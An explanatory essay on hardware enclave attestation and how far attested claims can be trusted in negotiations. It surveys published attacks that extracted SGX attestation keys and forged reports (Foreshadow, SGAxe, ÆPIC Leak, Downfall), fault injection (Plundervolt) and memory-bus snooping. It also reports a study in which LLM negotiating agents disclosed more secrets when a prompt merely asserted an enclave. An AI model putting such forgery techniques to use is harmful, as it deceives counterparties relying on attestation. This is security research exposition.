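# Attacks on trusted enclaves and the credibility of attested claims in negotiation

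## What an attested enclave proves, and what a negotiator can claim with it

A trusted enclave is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the people who administer it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign a short document, called an attestation report, that identifies the program inside. Intel and AMD build enclaves into their server chips largely for cloud customers, who run software on someone else's hardware and don't want the owner to read it. Negotiators can use enclaves too, because a party to a deal often knows something that would change the other side's mind if they believed it. An attestation report offers a way to support such a claim without handing over the evidence.

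Suppose the seller of a company tells a buyer that it holds a signed rival bid of at least $40 million. The buyer discounts the claim because sellers say such things whether or not they are true. The seller won't show the bid, because it promised the rival confidentiality and because the exact figure would tell the buyer how little it has to add to outbid the rival. Instead, the seller loads a small program into an enclave on its own server. The program reads the bid, checks the rival's digital signature, compares the price with $40 million and outputs a single yes. The seller sends the buyer this output with an attestation report. The seller is the claimant and the buyer is the counterparty. It matters that the seller is also the operator, meaning whoever physically holds and administers the machine.

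Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected parts of a single application, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The second kind of enclave is called a confidential virtual machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, describes the trade-off: SGX has the narrowest boundary, while a confidential virtual machine runs existing software unmodified but puts far more code inside the boundary. A bid checker needs very little code. If the seller runs it in a confidential virtual machine, the buyer must also rely on an entire operating system kernel, where any flaw might let a deliberately malformed bid file take over the program.

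### From loading the program to checking the signature

The hardware measures the program as it loads. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that comes out completely different if a single byte of the input changes. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD computes it. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, takes in the initial memory one page at a time and folds each page into a running hash:

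$$d_{i+1} = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(d_i,\ \mathrm{SHA384}(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the hash so far, $p_i$ the contents of the next page, $a_i$ the address where it goes, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. Each step includes the previous hash, so the final value depends on the contents, location and order of all the pages. On a typical SEV-SNP machine, it covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's starting state. It does not cover files read from disk after booting or the rival's bid, which the program reads only once it is running, so the measurement identifies the checker but not the data it checked.

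Next the buyer contributes a nonce, a random number used only once. Without it, the seller could answer with last month's report, from a time when there still was a bid. AMD's report format reserves 64 bytes for data that the program supplies, and the nonce goes there. Because 64 bytes is so little space, Asad and colleagues describe the standard workaround, in which the program writes a longer document, hashes it and puts the hash in the field. The bid checker's document could include the buyer's nonce, the $40 million threshold, the answer "yes" and a fingerprint of the bid. The fingerprint needs some random padding, or the buyer could recover the price by hashing one candidate bid after another. The fingerprint ties the seller to one document, because no other bid will match it if the sale ends in court.

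The hardware then signs the whole report: the measurement, the 64 bytes, and details of the chip and its firmware. The buyer fetches the signing key's certificates, follows them up to the vendor's root certificate and checks the signature. Asad and colleagues advise keeping one's own copy of the root, because an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a fake. These checks establish only that a genuine chip signed the report. The buyer still has to check that the report contains its own nonce, that the measurement matches the one it expected, that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent. Intel's verification is similar. When a machine's hardware and firmware are fully patched, an Intel verifier returns the trusted status, UpToDate.

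To avoid relying on the seller's word for the expected measurement, a careful buyer gets the source code, reads it, compiles it and computes the hash. This works only if the build is reproducible to the last byte, because a single timestamp that the compiler leaves in a file is enough to change the hash.

### The keys behind the signature

On AMD's chips, the Secure Processor does both the measuring and the signing. It signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the chip derives from its firmware version numbers and from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon during manufacture. Each chip therefore has its own key, which changes with every firmware update. The derivation is one-way, so somebody who learns the key for an old firmware version cannot calculate the key for the next. AMD certifies each VCEK with an intermediate key for that processor family, and certifies the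 intermediate key with its root key, which it keeps in dedicated security hardware.

Intel's chain has more links. A confidential virtual machine under TDX requests a report from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages such machines. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the processor assembles the report and attaches a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that an enclave can verify only on the same machine. Because a buyer in another city can't verify that checksum, the report goes to the Quoting Enclave, which verifies it and signs the report with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

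A buyer can trust the attestation key because another Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, has signed its public half. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, this happens when the Quoting Enclave first creates the key pair. The Provisioning Certification Enclave signs with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that the enclave derives the PCK from values specific to that processor and its patch level. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK that chains to Intel's root, so the buyer can trace the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK, and finally to Intel.

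Both of these helper enclaves are SGX enclaves, so TDX, the newer technology, cannot do remote attestation without SGX. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data centres, tells operators to enable SGX on any server that is to produce TDX quotes. Intel (2024) adds in a slide deck that a single set of PCK certificates serves both. A buyer who receives a TDX report is therefore also relying on SGX. If an attacker extracts the keys from the two helper enclaves, TDX's reports are worthless even if its own isolation is intact. Researchers have been extracting attestation keys from SGX since 2018. AMD keeps its signing key inside the Secure Processor, away from the cores that run everyone's software, so the weak point there is the Secure Processor's own firmware.

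### Three guarantees and the claims that rest on them

An enclave that works as its vendor intends provides secrecy, integrity and an authentic attestation report. Secrecy means that nobody outside can read the enclave's memory. Integrity means that nobody outside can alter the program or its data while it runs. Authenticity means that only genuine hardware could have signed the report, and only about a program that the hardware loaded. Claims in a negotiation depend on some of these properties more than others.

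"Your secret is deleted if there is no deal" is a claim about secrecy. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, proposed it for inventors, who must describe an idea to sell it but risk having it stolen when they do. An AI agent for the inventor and another for the investor bargain inside an enclave. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, reduce the enclave's program to a few lines: run the negotiation, return the contract if the agents agree, and return nothing if they don't. Everything else is deleted when the session ends. The claim is hard to check because it concerns the absence of a copy. If the investor operates the machine and can read its memory, the program still returns nothing when there is no deal, the attestation report still verifies, and the inventor learns of the theft only when a competing product appears, if at all.

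The agents also have to be convinced. A language model computes the same thing on an ordinary server as in an enclave, so its only information about where it is running comes from its prompt. Bottazzi and Park first prototyped an app that matched people by their private profiles, but could not score its results reliably. They next tried the board game Diplomacy, expecting private enclave talks to produce more alliances among AI players, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. They then tested ten models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, as the agent of an inventor answering a buyer's questions. Each model was run five times on each of ten inventions under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer gave away, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it merely asserted one. Adding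 a passing attestation to the assertion raised the average only to 0.47, while adding a failing one lowered it to 0.09.

The 0.47 figure includes seven models that disclosed more after a passing attestation and three that disclosed less, with GPT-4o disclosing 0.53 less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. That may be right, but the experiment ran outside any enclave, and the attestation tool was a stand-in that returned a result without a real report behind it. An agent that dismissed an unsupported "true" was not obviously making a mistake. A negotiator should worry more about the jump from 0.30 to 0.45, which took only a sentence in the prompt.

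The claim "my agent follows this program" rests on integrity. A buyer might announce that its bidding agent will split any surplus equally, or will walk away above a fixed price and cannot be persuaded otherwise. The measurement shows which program started, and integrity keeps the operator from changing the rules partway through. However, *SinClave* (2023) points out that an SGX quote reflects the enclave as it was at initialisation and does not show later changes by the enclave itself. An AI agent's model weights and instructions, which determine much of its conduct, may well load after that moment. A report that covers only the loader therefore commits the agent to almost nothing. To cover the weights and instructions too, the loader must check them against a hash in its own measured code, or record them. TDX has extra registers to which running code can add measurements of whatever it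 loads.

The rival bid is a claim of the type "this program checked this fact", so it depends mainly on the authenticity of the report and almost as much on integrity. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public-sector version, in which a funding agency scores grant proposals with an AI model and wants to keep the scoring rules from applicants. For each proposal, an enclave would sign a bundle that links a hash of the original submission, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, the measurement of the model and rubric, and the score. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the rubric, that the agency applied the declared rubric to the unaltered proposal.

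The $40 million claim depends on secrecy because the attestation key must stay secret. The enclave doesn't need to hide the bid, since the seller already has it and the program never sends it to the buyer. But on Intel's machines the attestation key sits in the Quoting Enclave, and a seller who can read that enclave's memory doesn't need to run the bid checker. It can write a report with the right measurement, the buyer's nonce and a yes, then sign it, and the forged report will pass verification. The seller could use the same key to fake a deletion promise or a commitment about an agent, since all such claims reach the counterparty through a signature. A failure of secrecy in the Quoting Enclave therefore defeats the other two guarantees as well.

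### What a report leaves open even when it is genuine

Even if nobody has broken the enclave, the report does not prove that the inputs are true. A relative of the seller can sign a bid for $40 million, and the program will confirm that the signature is valid and the price sufficient. How much this matters depends on the code. If the program accepts whatever public key the seller supplies, the seller can generate a key and sign the rival bid itself, so a yes from the program is no evidence that a rival exists. If the measured code contains a fixed list of keys that belong to known investment firms, the seller needs one of those firms to cooperate in faking a bid. Even a real bid may be conditional on financing. The rival may also have withdrawn it by telephone the day before, and the nonce would not reveal this because it shows only that the check took place after the buyer asked.

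A report also does not prove that the code is correct. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion." The hardware measures a program with a back door the same way it measures one without. If the bid checker misreads a price in yen as a price in dollars, the enclave still protects the faulty checker from interference. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grants, where attestation can show that the right model read the right proposal but not whether the score was any good. A buyer is worse off with closed-source software, because the buyer can confirm that a particular binary ran but has no practical way to find out what it does. Reports also do not cover leaks through side channels, such as timing, or anything that happens to the program after launch, including a successful break-in through a flaw in its own code.

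A claimant can also withhold reports. Neither vendor promises availability, because whoever controls the power switch can always turn the machine off. In a negotiation, the claimant can therefore choose which reports the counterparty sees. The seller may run the checker on every letter of interest in its files and send only the positive result. That is harmless for the claim that at least one bid reaches $40 million. It would be quite misleading for a claim such as "an independent valuation program puts the company at $40 million", if the seller had tried six valuation programs first. A buyer can limit the damage by choosing the program, and by treating it as a warning sign when it asks for a report and gets none.

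### The vendors' threat model

A threat model is a list of the attackers a design is meant to withstand. AMD's (2020) threat model for SEV-SNP is strict about software. AMD trusts the chip, the Secure Processor and the protected virtual machine, and assumes that everything else is malicious and may be conspiring, including the machine's firmware, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), device drivers, plug-in devices and the other virtual machines. Intel's white paper on TDX has a similar list and explicitly names the platform's administrator as untrusted.

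AMD's paper on physical attacks says that memory encryption can defeat a thief who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere. It places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope because AMD judged, in January 2020, that they were very complex and needed considerable local access and resources. Intel's technical paper (2026) states the company's position on physical attacks for two modes of memory protection. The cryptographic mode adds a short check code to each line of memory.

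| What the attacker tries to do | By software, either mode | By physical access, logical mode | By physical access, cryptographic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read protected memory | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Alter protected memory | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Put back an old copy of memory | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The encryption only partly protects against physical reading because it is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who watches the bus for long enough can learn to recognise values. In October 2025 researchers reported doing this on current server memory. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel left its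 earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025).

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, grants that the attacks need physical access but objects that this is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. Asad and colleagues side with the vendors and read the bus attacks as confirming that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. They acknowledge, however, that in most clouds one company both operates the hypervisor and hosts the hardware, so a customer must distrust it in the first role while trusting it in the second. Intel's threat model covers an administrator who attacks through software, but not one who opens the case and attacks the hardware.

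An ordinary cloud customer can tolerate this odd position because the cloud company has many other customers, a reputation to lose and usually nothing to gain from one tenant's data. Schneier's complaint has much more force when the host is the seller with the $40 million bid. The seller owns the server, can keep it in a locked room for as long as it likes, and stands to gain if the buyer believes a false report. In this negotiation, the vendors' assumption that the physical host will behave amounts to assuming that the seller is honest, which is what the buyer wanted the report to establish.

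Moving the program to a machine that neither party owns would help, since the company hosting it would then have no interest in the sale. The buyer would need some other way to confirm the move, because a valid signature can be traced to a genuine chip but doesn't show whose building the chip is in.

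## 2018 to 2023: attestation keys taken from Intel SGX through processor faults

The certificates behind an Intel report trace back to a genuine chip, but they prove little once someone has extracted that chip's attestation key. Between 2018 and 2023, at least three research projects extracted attestation keys from SGX by using software to exploit flaws in the processors, without opening the computer's case or breaking any of Intel's cryptography. The best known is *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018).

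### What people believed about SGX

Intel introduced SGX with its Skylake processors. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the promise as secure execution on a machine that an adversary controls. Intel's documentation stated that nobody outside an enclave could read or write its memory, whatever their privileges on the machine. When encrypted data came back from main memory, the processor also checked that nobody had altered them or substituted an older copy. Intel designed this first version to resist even a probe on the memory bus, while its current server chips resist such probes only partly.

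Intel did not claim that SGX protected against side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Researchers had already stolen secrets from enclaves this way, but always by exploiting a weakness in the enclave's own code, which a careful developer could remove. At the start of 2018, SGX even seemed unaffected by Meltdown, a new attack that let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory.

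### How Foreshadow read an enclave

To avoid spending much of its time idle, a processor uses speculative execution. It executes later instructions before earlier checks and memory accesses finish, assuming that nothing will go wrong, and discards the results if something does. The discarded instructions cannot change the program's results, but they can load data into the cache, the small, fast memory on the chip, where the data stay. Data in the cache arrive sooner than data from main memory, so anyone who times memory accesses can work out what the discarded instructions accessed.

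Meltdown used this to read forbidden memory. The processor blocked the access, but only after the next instructions had used the value. Meltdown failed against SGX because reading enclave memory from outside normally raises no error. The processor returns a dummy value instead, so the instructions running ahead have no secret to leak.

Van Bulck and colleagues found a way around the dummy value. The processor supplies it only after the address has passed an ordinary permission check, which uses tables that the operating system maintains. An attacker who controls those tables can mark an enclave's page as absent, so the check fails before the processor supplies the dummy value. Affected chips still worked out a physical address from the invalid entry and looked for it in the first-level (L1) cache, which is closest to the core. If the enclave's data were there, the instructions running ahead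 received the real value. Memory encryption did not prevent this, because it applies only to data outside the processor.

The attack takes one byte at a time. The instructions running ahead use the secret byte to pick one slot in a table of 256, one for each possible byte value. The processor then discards their results, and the attacker times an access to every slot. If slot 77 responds faster than the rest, the byte was 77.

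The attack works only if the data is already in the L1 cache. Running the enclave may put it there, but an operator can do so more reliably by reloading the enclave's pages. SGX lets the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out of protected memory when space runs short and bring them back later. When a page returns, the processor decrypts it and leaves the whole page in the L1 cache. The operator can therefore read the memory of an enclave that isn't running.

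Van Bulck and colleagues point out that Foreshadow works even if the enclave's code is perfect, so careful programming is no defence against it. SgxPectre, an attack from about the same time, needed particular patterns in the enclave's code, which a developer could in theory remove.

### From a sealed file to an accepted report

Intel's Quoting Enclave, which signs reports, has to keep its attestation key when the computer is switched off. It seals the key, encrypting it with another key that the processor derives for a particular enclave or its developer, and leaves the encrypted file on the ordinary disk. The operator can copy this file but normally cannot decrypt it.

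Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow to read the sealing key from the Quoting Enclave's memory. With it they decrypted the file that held the attestation key, which let them sign a report with any measurement they liked. Intel ran an online service that checked reports for counterparties, and it approved the counterfeits even though the program behind them was running outside SGX, entirely under the researchers' control. Intel's experts had written the Quoting Enclave with extra precautions, such as erasing sensitive data as soon as possible, but none of these helped because the fault was in the processor.

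A stolen attestation key also exposes secrets that the other side sends. Attestation is usually the first step in setting up an encrypted connection to an enclave. With a forged report, the operator can substitute its own encryption key for the enclave's, read everything that arrives and pass it on. In the previous section's example, an inventor reveals an idea only to a negotiating program on the investor's server. The investor could read the idea without breaking into that program's memory, because the inventor's software would encrypt it to the investor's encryption key.

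### Why one stolen key was so hard to find

At the time, SGX signed its reports with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. Each member of the group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures. The verifier learns that some member signed but not which one. Intel wanted this for privacy, because an ordinary signature would let every service that asked for attestation recognise the same computer.

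A forger can copy one stolen key into any number of fake enclaves, and the same anonymity prevents counterparties from distinguishing the forged reports from those of honest machines. Van Bulck and colleagues write that the keys they extracted affect "millions of devices", presumably in this sense, since they did not attack millions of machines. Intel could revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. These researchers reported theirs, but a dishonest seller would be unlikely to do so.

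Suppose a broker sells forged reports to fifty companies, each of which claims to hold a rival bid. If the reports carry fully anonymous EPID signatures, buyers who compare them can't tell that they were signed with the same chip's key. With Intel's newer per-processor certificates, those buyers could see that fifty unrelated sellers had apparently run their bid checkers on one chip, but the certificates are little help to a buyer with one report from one seller.

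### Plundervolt: making the enclave miscalculate

Foreshadow reads an enclave's secrets, while *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) directly changes what the enclave computes. A processor needs a higher voltage to run reliably at a higher speed, and it adjusts the two together to save power. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let privileged software lower the voltage without lowering the speed. A brief drop of roughly a tenth to a quarter of a volt left most of the machine working normally but made some multiplications give wrong results.

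SGX's memory protection cannot catch such an error, because it happens inside the processor before the result reaches memory. The processor then encrypts and authenticates the wrong number as if it were correct. Murdock and colleagues could not disturb simple operations such as addition, but they disturbed multiplication and the built-in instructions for AES, a standard encryption method, and this was enough to recover secret keys.

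Their attack on RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how much a single error can give away. The public key contains a number $n = pq$ and an exponent $e$, and the security of the scheme depends on keeping the primes $p$ and $q$ secret. To save time, the software computes a signature on the message $x$ separately modulo $p$ and modulo $q$, then combines the halves. If a fault spoils only the half modulo $p$, the faulty signature $y'$ is still correct modulo $q$. Raising it to the power $e$ gives back $x$ modulo $q$ but not modulo $p$, so a greatest common divisor reveals one of the primes:

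$$q = \gcd\big((y')^e - x,\ n\big)$$

As a toy example, let $n = 55$, $e = 3$ and $x = 7$, so that the correct signature is 28. If a fault turns it into 6, then $6^3 - 7 = 209$. The greatest common divisor of 209 and 55 is 11, one of the secret primes. Murdock and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit key from an enclave in the same way, using one faulty result and negligible calculation. They also recovered a full AES key from an enclave in a couple of minutes.

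Plundervolt showed that a voltage drop could corrupt two instructions on which attestation depends. One derives an enclave's secret keys, and the other produces the report that an enclave passes to the Quoting Enclave on the same machine. But a corrupted key or checksum only makes attestation fail, and Murdock and colleagues did not extract an attestation key or forge a report. The wrong outputs might reveal something about the processor's permanent secrets, a question they left to future work. Plundervolt is therefore good evidence that an operator could break SGX's integrity, but only a hint that the same method might yield attestation keys.

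A processor fault can mislead a negotiator even when the signature is genuine. In another experiment, Murdock and colleagues built an enclave that approved programs only if their author appeared on a list. A faulty multiplication made it look for the list at the wrong address, in memory that the attacker had filled. A bid checker with a fixed list of investment firms could fail in the same way, giving the seller a false yes with an authentic report. However, the experiment needed a list of about 530,000 entries because small multiplications were hard to disturb without crashing the machine. A checker with a list of a few dozen firms would be much harder to attack.

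Intel responded by letting firmware switch off the voltage control and by including the state of that control in attestation. Murdock and colleagues doubted that this dealt with the cause. They pointed out that the processor sends its voltage requests to a separate chip over an unauthenticated connection, so somebody with physical access might change the voltage there, as researchers later did.

### Three more leaks, on machines with earlier patches

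By 2020 Intel had revoked the attestation keys that Foreshadow exposed and had patched its processors against several related attacks. One fix overwrote certain internal buffers whenever the processor switched between programs, so that no old data remained for an attacker to read. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) got around this by moving the victim's data from the L1 cache into one of those buffers after the overwrite. Attackers could therefore choose what to leak, whereas in earlier attacks of this kind they had to wait for something interesting to pass through a buffer.

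SGAxe, their version of the attack for SGX, obtained attestation keys from the Quoting Enclave on a fully updated machine that Intel considered trusted, and Intel's service accepted the forged reports. A buyer in 2020 who had learned from Foreshadow to insist on a fully patched machine would still have accepted a forgery.

As a demonstration, Van Schaik and colleagues set up a Twitter bot that offered to sign anyone's report with a stolen key. Its users didn't need to own an SGX machine or know how to attack one. A seller's lack of technical skill is therefore poor evidence in a negotiation that its report is genuine, because the seller may have bought the forgery from someone more capable.

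In *ÆPIC Leak* (2022), Borrello, Kogler and colleagues reported a much simpler flaw in Intel's newer processors. The part of the processor that manages interrupts presents its settings as a small block of memory. Only the first 4 bytes of every 16 have a defined meaning, and Intel tells programmers not to touch the other 12. When software read those 12 bytes, affected processors returned leftover data from a buffer between two levels of cache, including data from enclaves. Because an ordinary read returned the secret directly, the attacker didn't need to time anything or exploit discarded instructions.

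Borrello and colleagues could leak data even from an enclave that wasn't running, by swapping its pages out and back in. They read enclave memory at about 335 bytes per second with a 92% success rate, and extracted the attestation key from Intel's Quoting Enclave. They don't report whether Intel classed the machine as trusted, but even up-to-date machines were vulnerable because Intel had not yet fixed the flaw. Their only short-term advice was to disable the faulty interface or to stop relying on SGX.

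This flaw posed less risk to cloud customers than it would to a buyer relying on a seller's enclave. An attacker needs privileged access to the processor, and cloud companies' software normally keeps customers' virtual machines from reaching the faulty interface. A seller who runs its own server has that privileged access. In January 2022, a month after Borrello and colleagues reported the flaw, Intel announced that it was dropping SGX from the affected desktop and laptop processors. It kept SGX on servers, including an affected generation of its Xeon chips.

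*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) disclosed an attack of the same name on Intel processors that had been on the market since 2014. The attack exploits gather, an instruction that collects values from scattered places in memory. Intel's implementation could pass on old data from an internal buffer that other programs also used. Intel's earlier patches did not clear this buffer because nobody outside the company had known that it leaked.

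Moghimi tested SGX in its highest security configuration, with the latest patches and hyperthreading disabled. He stole a 128-bit sealing key in four pieces, running the attack for ten seconds on each and sometimes repeating it when unrelated data interfered. He did not report extracting an attestation key or having a forged report accepted, so he demonstrated one step less than Foreshadow or SGAxe. But Van Bulck and colleagues had needed a sealing key to open the Quoting Enclave's file in 2018. Moghimi concludes that nobody could trust SGX enclaves any longer, which seems right for affected machines without a fix.

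### Replacing the keys after a flaw

Patching a processor does not by itself restore trust in its reports. The attacker may already have copied the attestation key, and a remote counterparty can't see whether the operator has installed the patch. Intel therefore follows a patch with a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is the hardware and software on which an enclave's security depends. The processor derives its keys partly from its patch level, so a patched machine gets new ones. Intel certifies the new keys and stops treating the old ones as up to date. Enclaves on the machine also have to reseal their stored secrets, because the old sealing key may have leaked.

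The recovery protects the counterparty. A patch normally benefits whoever installs it, but here the operator installs it to protect someone else, so a seller who plans to forge a report has an incentive to leave its server unpatched. The buyer is safe from that only once its verifier refuses unpatched machines.

Getting to that point takes several steps, which Van Schaik and colleagues describe for SGAxe. Intel first sends corrected microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, to computer manufacturers. The manufacturers build it into firmware updates, which their customers install. Intel also carries out the TCB recovery and invalidates all previous attestation keys. If Intel invalidated the keys on the day it finished the patch, it would cut off every honest operator whose manufacturer was still preparing an update. But while Intel waits, a forger can keep using an old key.

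Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, cite SGX.Fail, a study of attacks on commercial products that used SGX, as an example of this problem. In both cases they quote, the vendor could not meet its original security goals. SGX.Fail attributes this "presumably" to "SGX's long update timelines" and the difficulty of updating machines by hand. The vendors had to choose between security and convenience, and security suffered. A company that turns away every unpatched machine loses paying customers, many of whom can do nothing until their manufacturer releases an update.

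Verification can return results other than yes or no, so a buyer must decide which ones to accept. After Plundervolt, Intel's service was to return "configuration needed" for machines whose owners had not disabled the voltage control. An honest seller could easily get this result by overlooking a firmware setting, but a dishonest seller could also get it and blame the firmware. The buyer can refuse anything short of UpToDate and ask the seller to fix the machine. If the seller can't do so before the deal closes, the buyer should treat the claim as if it had no enclave behind it.

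Even the strictest buyer has no protection before a patch exists. Van Bulck and colleagues at KU Leuven told Intel about Foreshadow on 3 January 2018, and it became public that August. Moghimi reported Downfall on 24 August 2022 and, at Intel's request, kept it secret until Intel released its fix in August 2023. For about a year and a half in total, Intel and a few researchers knew that SGX had a serious flaw while counterparties had no reason to reject a report. Secrecy was reasonable, since publishing earlier would have let others use the attack before a fix was ready. But it meant that UpToDate reflected only the patches Intel had released, even when Intel knew of unpatched flaws.

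### A signature that was good on the day

Suppose the buyer received the seller's report about the $40 million bid in March 2023, from a server that had every available patch but whose processor was vulnerable to Downfall. The signature would be valid, the measurement would match, and the verifier would find nothing out of date. Intel had known about the flaw since August 2022, but it did not become public until August 2023, when the buyer would probably have already paid for the company.

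Even after learning about the flaw in August, the buyer would not know whether the seller had cheated, because a TCB recovery shows only that a machine was vulnerable. Van Bulck and colleagues think it unlikely that a victim could detect Foreshadow afterwards, because the attack leaves no trace in typical log files and an attacker who administers the machine could alter the logs. An honest seller can't prove that it didn't attack the Quoting Enclave, so an old report loses much of its value even if it was true.

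The buyer had more reason to worry in March if someone outside the small circle of researchers was likely to know of the flaw. In 2020 Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no malicious use of CacheOut or SGAxe, but this is only mildly reassuring because such attacks are not easy to detect. Two teams found Foreshadow independently and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other, and several groups reported the leak behind CacheOut. If university researchers keep finding the same flaws at about the same time, a well-funded attacker could plausibly find one too and keep it secret. Attackers had about nine years to find the flaw behind Downfall.

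A seller who wants to forge a report about a rival bid needs a working attack before the buyer decides, so a flaw discovered after that does not affect the sale. A promise of secrecy, however, has to hold for as long as the secret is valuable. Kisand and Randmets warn that secrets entrusted to an enclave today could leak through vulnerabilities discovered later. An investor who hosts a negotiation could keep a copy of any sealed files, leave the server unpatched and wait for someone to publish a way to extract the sealing key. An inventor should therefore check that the negotiating program never writes the idea to disk, even in sealed form. If it does, the promise that the idea will be "deleted if there is no deal" depends on that processor staying secure for years after the talks end.

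## 2020 to 2024: server enclaves give up memory integrity for size

Foreshadow and its successors got around SGX's memory encryption by reading secrets inside the processor. Researchers call the first version of SGX client SGX because Intel built it mainly for desktops and laptops, and it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server enclaves can now cover a terabyte, but Intel gave up most of the protection against memory tampering to reach that size, and AMD's enclaves never had that protection.

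### How client SGX protected its memory

Client SGX kept a counter for each block of memory and raised it at every write. In simplified form, it encrypted contents $m$ at address $p$ as

$$c = m \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(p, n)$$

where $K$ is a secret key inside the processor, $n$ is the counter and $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. Because $n$ keeps changing, writing the same data twice to the same address produces two unrelated ciphertexts. The processor also stored a message authentication code for each block. If somebody altered the block without knowing the key, the code no longer matched and the processor locked up.

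The code does not guarantee freshness, the property that memory returns the latest data rather than an older copy. An attacker could save a block with its counter and code, then restore all three later, and they would still match. Suppose an inventor's agent runs on the investor's server and will answer only three questions. If the investor could restore the old question count after each answer, it could keep asking until it had the whole idea.

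To prevent this, client SGX arranged its counters in a tree. Each counter covered eight below it and changed whenever one of them did. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where the investor couldn't restore an old value. An old block therefore no longer matched the counters above it.

Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, puts the memory overhead of the tree and codes at roughly 25%, and each access to protected memory could require several more to check the tree. Each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can protect by eight, so going from 512 megabytes to a terabyte would take four more levels. At the same overhead, the tree and codes would take up about 250 gigabytes.

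### The 2020 attack on the memory bus

Even client SGX did not hide which addresses a program used. The processor has to send them to the memory modules unencrypted, because standard modules cannot decrypt them. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) showed how much these addresses reveal in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They fitted a desktop computer that had SGX with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket, which copied the addresses to a signal analyser.

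One of their targets was a spell checker. It keeps each dictionary word at its own place in memory, so looking up a word produces a recognisable series of addresses. Anyone with the same public dictionary can work out the words from the addresses. The processor's cache hides many of these accesses, since data already in the cache don't cross the bus. Lee and colleagues therefore modified the operating system's SGX driver to make the enclave's important pages compete for a small part of the cache.

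With this, they recovered 96% of the words in a random 10,000-word document, up from 44%. They also recovered 82% of the words in e-mails that a database was indexing. *The Wizard of Oz* constantly repeats the same words, so they also had to run other programs to push data out of the cache, and then recovered 85% of the text's words. The enclave ran at most 36% slower, which its owner could easily attribute to a busy machine.

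The spell-checker results somewhat overstate what an attacker could recover. The matching program produced several likely reconstructions, and Lee and colleagues scored the one closest to the true document, but a real attacker wouldn't have that document to compare against. They also ran each setting only once, because they had limited access to the analyser, which belonged to the memory manufacturer SK Hynix. Still, an investor hosting an inventor's agent wouldn't need to recover every word to understand the idea.

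Lee and colleagues found a comparable analyser for sale at $170,000 and less capable ones for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Later papers mostly repeated the purchase price.

The attack did not produce an attestation key or a forged report. Cryptographic programmers already had a defence against this kind of leak in constant-time code, where neither the timing nor the sequence of memory addresses it accesses depends on the secret. Rewriting a whole application this way is usually impractical, but a signing routine is small enough to rewrite.

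### What the server designs left out

Intel engineers explain the change in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021). Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, and checking the tree slowed down any program that used a lot of protected memory. Without the tree, the only remaining delay was a small one for encryption. Server SGX could protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor, or a terabyte on a machine with two.

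The counters went along with the tree. Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt a 16-byte block in essentially this way:

$$c = \mathrm{AES}_K\big(m \oplus T(p)\big) \oplus T(p)$$

Here $T(p)$ is a value that depends on the address and stays the same until the machine restarts. It makes equal data at different addresses encrypt differently. But the encryption is deterministic, because nothing in the formula except the data changes between two writes to the same address.

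| Enclave | Protected memory | Ciphertext changes at every write | Cryptographic check for altered data | Check for old copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | Up to 512 MB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Up to 512 GB per processor | No | No | No |
| TDX | No special limit | No | Optional | No |
| SEV-SNP | No special limit | No | No | No |

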